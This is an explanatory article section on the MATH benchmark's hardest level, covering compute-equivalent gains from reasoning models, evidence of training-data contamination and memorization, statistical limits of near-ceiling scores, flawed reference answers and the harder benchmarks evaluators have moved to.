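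### How much compute the gain was worth

The gain from reasoning can also be measured by how much bigger a conventional model would have to be to match it. Epoch AI found that Level 5 scores rose by about 17 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in the main phase of training. It called this trend much noisier than the one for GPQA Diamond, and it left out o1 and several other top models because it had no compute estimates for them.

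Scores varied widely even among models trained with similar compute. Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each took about 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but they scored 22%, 39% and 58%. DeepSeek-V2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-4's estimated compute and scored more than twice as high, 46% against 21%. Better data and methods evidently mattered a great deal, so a developer could not expect to gain 17 points just by making the same model bigger.

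In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute a conventional model would need to match a reasoning model's score. For one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to score, then read off the compute at which the curve reaches the score of a reasoning model, such as o1. It divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, the conventional model that o1 was probably built on, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. On MATH Level 5 and two other tests, early reasoning models gained roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have brought. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training itself added less than 20% to the compute.

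The two analyses don't agree well. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from GPT-4o's 48% to 90% would take about 300 times as much compute. A likely reason is that later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute. Fitting a curve to their scores attributes the gains from both to compute, so the curve rises steeply and o1's improvement corresponds to a smaller multiple. Epoch AI acknowledges that ignoring other algorithmic progress could lead it to underestimate the gain from reasoning.

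The method is also fragile at high scores. An S-curve is almost flat near the top, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. On a standard logistic curve that rises 17 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest, going from 94% to 97% takes about twelve times the compute. An error of a few points in o1's score could change the answer a lot.

Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", and the analysts assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Switching from the older model to the newer one without extended thinking gave about half the gain, and turning on extended thinking gave the rest. The total gain was again around tenfold, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times.

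That split is rough. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the half that Epoch AI attributes to training came from extra thinking. Anthropic described the model as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may have made other improvements too. The pairing of GPT-4o with later OpenAI models is also a guess, and Epoch AI thinks o3 may well have been built on GPT-4.1.

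R1-Zero comes closer to a controlled experiment, because its developers took a known base model and trained it further with only reinforcement learning. It gained about 35 points on Level 5. But its answers grew longer throughout training, so the effect of better reasoning is still mixed with the effect of longer reasoning.

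## Contamination, the score ceiling and the end of the benchmark's usefulness

A model that scores 98% on Level 5 may have trained on the problems, in which case its score is too high. Even if the score is accurate, it is of little use for comparing the model with other leading models, which also score 97% or 98%.

### How test problems reached training data

Hendrycks and colleagues released the test problems with worked solutions in 2021, so both may be in the training data of any model trained on web text since then. Some of the material is much older than the benchmark. On 2 January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (AoPS, 2025) sent a takedown notice to Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, which published it. AoPS claimed that MATH seemed to come entirely from Alcumus, its online practice system. It compared the texts with a script and found that more than 10,000 of the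 12,500 problems had a similarity score of 95 or above. It suspected that the other 2,000 or so included more Alcumus problems in older or slightly different wording. It said that some of the problems came from contests, with permission, and that its staff had written the others and all of the solutions. One problem, about a plank laid across a circular fountain, is from a 2005 contest, and AoPS dates its own copy to 2007.

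This is one side's claim in a copyright dispute, and it doesn't show which models trained on the problems. Hugging Face disabled access to its copy, and its *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* now describes the dataset without providing it. This doesn't affect models that had already trained on the problems, and other copies remain online. The dispute also made contamination harder to study, because Epoch AI withholds its Level 5 transcripts, where an outsider would look for signs of recall, such as a right answer after hardly any working.

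Some developers have openly trained on test problems. Lightman and colleagues, who worried about overfitting to the original training problems, trained on 4,500 of the test problems and held back 500, chosen at random, as MATH-500. Their training pool must therefore have included about nine tenths of the Level 5 test problems, or roughly 1,190 of the 1,324. A model trained on the same split would mostly be answering questions from its own training data on Epoch AI's test. According to the *MATH-500* article on Systems-Analysis.ru, Lightman and colleagues also thought that some MATH problems had probably appeared in their models' pretraining data. They searched their additional mathematical text for copies, but string matching can miss paraphrases.

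### Tests for memorization

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had memorized MATH-500 questions by cutting the questions short and asking the models to finish them. One problem is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then solved it. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B made up a different question.

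The table gives the share of MATH-500 questions that each model completed exactly.

| Model | Shown first 80% | Shown first 60% | Shown first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Shown only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Llama's results give a rough idea of how often a model can guess the rest of a question. On 100 problems from May 2025, after the Qwen models came out, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions from the first 60% and answered only 2% correctly. It is hard to see how the model could have done so well on MATH-500 without having trained on it.

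It is much less clear how much the exposure added to Qwen's ordinary MATH-500 score. A model may remember a problem it could have solved anyway, and Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen models also did well on newer problems.

"Reasoning or Memorization?" found that prior exposure to test problems can mislead researchers who study reasoning training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose, while Llama's did not. On newly generated arithmetic problems of five and ten steps, only rewards for correct answers produced steady improvement. The paper's explanation is that random rewards taught Qwen the expected answer format and made it more likely to retrieve answers it already knew. Because correct rewards still worked on the new problems, the finding casts doubt on some MATH-500 results, not on reinforcement learning in general.

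The main experiments covered six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, four from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama 3.1, so their results don't provide evidence about o1 or GPT-5.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models, including early reasoning models, on altered Level 5 problems without letting them run code. Twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 problems in two ways, changing as few words as possible. A simple change, usually to the numbers, left the method of solution intact, while a hard change made the original method fail. Both changed the answer, so a model could not succeed by recalling the original one.

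| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The scores of MetaMath-13B, an older model specialized in mathematics, show the effect of memorization. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath solved 32% of the original training problems and 5% of the original test problems. After the simple changes, its score on the training problems fell to 7%. o1-mini's scores don't show this effect. It solved 94% of the original training problems and 95% of the original test problems, and 93% and 97% after the simple changes. It can't have relied much on remembered answers, though it may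 have learned the methods from published solutions.

The drop after hard changes is more difficult to interpret. Huang and colleagues intended these versions to need harder techniques and accept that the set is more difficult, so even a model that had never seen MATH would be expected to do worse. Some of the errors do look like memorization. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups and 10 are consecutive, which gives 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a random order, and the first and second must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The person in the middle seat therefore also has to present second, which happens a third of the time, so the correct answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the original answer of 1/12.

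The researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% of them to this sort of memorization, in which a model applies a familiar method or assumption where it no longer fits. If the same share held for all 60 of its errors on the hard set, memorization would explain 24 of them, or about nine of the 16 points it lost. With only 20 errors read, this estimate is very rough, and it measures a habit of reasoning rather than whether the model had seen the test.

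The scores on the 279 original problems are not comparable with Epoch AI's. o1-mini got 94% on these problems, but 81% in Epoch AI's first release. The 279 problems may be easier than Level 5 as a whole, or the difference may come from the prompts and marking.

### Results on new contests

Contests held after a model's release test it with less risk of contamination. Balunović and colleagues run models on new contests as they appear. In 2025 they used four with numerical answers, the AIME and three harder ones run by universities, for a total of 130 problems. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across the four and scored 95.0% on the AIME, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants. GPT-5 came out months after these contests, so contamination could still have affected its results. The same researchers found strong signs of contamination on the 2024 AIME.

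The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 is better evidence. Several unreleased models, including a version of Google's Deep Think, solved five of the six new problems. All six require full proofs and are far harder than Level 5 problems.

Epoch AI sorted the 2025 AIME results by difficulty, using the AoPS contest ratings. Several models scored above 95% on the first 13 of the exam's 15 questions, which are rated 2 to 5. On the last two, which are rated 6, GPT-5 had the best score, 69%. That score covers only four problems, two from each version of the exam, and GPT-5 solved each of them at least once in four attempts. MATH's problems come largely from the AIME and easier contests, so most of Level 5 probably falls in the difficulty range where several models score above 95% on recent problems.

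A model could therefore plausibly score 98% on Level 5 without any contamination. Contamination could still have added a point or two, and the contest results are too coarse to rule that out. GPT-5's 95% on the AIME, for example, means six wrong answers out of 120, to only 30 different problems. The scores of small open models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B are more suspect.

### Why honest scores stopped separating models

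Suppose that GPT-5's 98.1% owes nothing to contamination. If a model gets a share p of n problems right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that answers 98.1% of 1,324 problems correctly, the standard error is about 0.4 points. The model has missed about 25 problems, and a lead of 0.3 points is just under four problems.

When two models answer the same questions, a comparison can ignore the ones that both get right or both miss. This doesn't help much when both scores are near the ceiling. If one model misses 25 problems and another misses 29, with 20 in common, they differ on 14 problems. The first model misses five of these and the second misses nine. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time.

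Oddly, the standard error is smaller here than in the middle of the scale, where it is about 1.4 points. The reason that the test nevertheless gets worse at the top is that each point comes to stand for a much larger difference in ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

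C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of the test. The slope α is large if the problems are all about equally hard and small if their difficulty varies a lot. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Solving for capability gives

C − D = ln(p/(1 − p))/α

A model needs 0.04/α more capability to go from 50% to 51%, but 0.76/α more, or 19 times as much, to go from 98.1% to 99.1%. The standard error in units of capability is more than three times as large at 98.1% as at 50%.

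The formula simplifies by reducing everything a model can do to one number. Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which scores rise in a straight line and stop at 100%, and it fitted their data about equally well. In that version, a perfect score shows only that a model's capability is above a certain level.

### Wrong reference answers

Both versions assume that a perfect model would score 100%, which is false if some of the reference answers are wrong. If 1% were wrong, a perfect model would score 99%, and GPT-5's 98.1% would correspond to about 0.75/α more capability than the formula gives. By the same formula, that is about the difference in capability between models scoring 50% and 68%.

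The best-studied case is GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Stanford AI Lab worked from a list of 88 flawed questions out of 997. Some are ambiguous, some have a wrong reference answer, and on others the marking software rejects good answers. DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score of the models compared to the second-highest after the revision. *KisMATH* (2025) gives a lower error rate for the same test, about 2%, based on 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions in a sample of 1,000. *KisMATH* looked for errors where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the reference answer, so it would have missed any that o3 reproduced.

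*ASyMOB* (2025) cites rates of up to 5–10% for labelling and formatting errors together in mathematics tests in general. In one example from another benchmark, a stray comma has turned the reference answer into "½, √x", so a program that checks answers against it will reject the correct answer, ½√x.

None of these error rates is for MATH, and GPT-5's score suggests that Level 5 is cleaner. A model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the reference answer is wrong. Since GPT-5 missed only about 25 problems, probably no more than about 25 reference answers, or 2%, are wrong. There could be more if GPT-5 had memorized wrong answers, which would itself be a sign of contamination. Even 13 wrong reference answers could account for half of GPT-5's misses, and a ranking of the top models would then depend partly on errors in the answer key.

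Strong models still make real mistakes. Vals AI shows a model's attempt at 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°. The model correctly rewrites the sum as 3 plus three squares, which it calculates as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. It then adds the squares to get 8 instead of 9, so it answers 11 instead of 12.

### What evaluators use now

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it wrote that MATH no longer distinguished between the best models. Epoch AI described Level 5 as "now reaching saturation" and added its harder mock AIME, as well as FrontierMath, its own collection of extremely difficult problems. Vals AI stopped running MATH-500 on new models and archived the results. In its last ranking, from 9 January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 96.4%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%. Each gap between these scores is one problem out of 500. Vals AI also wondered whether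 models had trained on the test.

Level 5 is still useful in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a larger set of results. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists Level 5 among the 59 tests used to score 264 models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at 21% and 48%, are on the steep part of the curve, where Level 5 distinguishes well between models. Models tested on both Level 5 and a harder benchmark link the two scales, so the index can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they share no tests.

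Harder tests can contain many errors. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for the three lower tiers and 40% for the top tier, many times any plausible rate for Level 5. Epoch has since released a second version and rescales the old scores to account for the errors.

By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the FrontierMath problems at least once. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of a general index, on which it scored 166. These scores are not percentages and can exceed 100.

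Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the designers of new reasoning tests have to give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and problems that human experts solve better than AI does. MATH had all four in 2021. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced in September 2026, lacks the last. Its 68 problems were still open in August 2026, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget.
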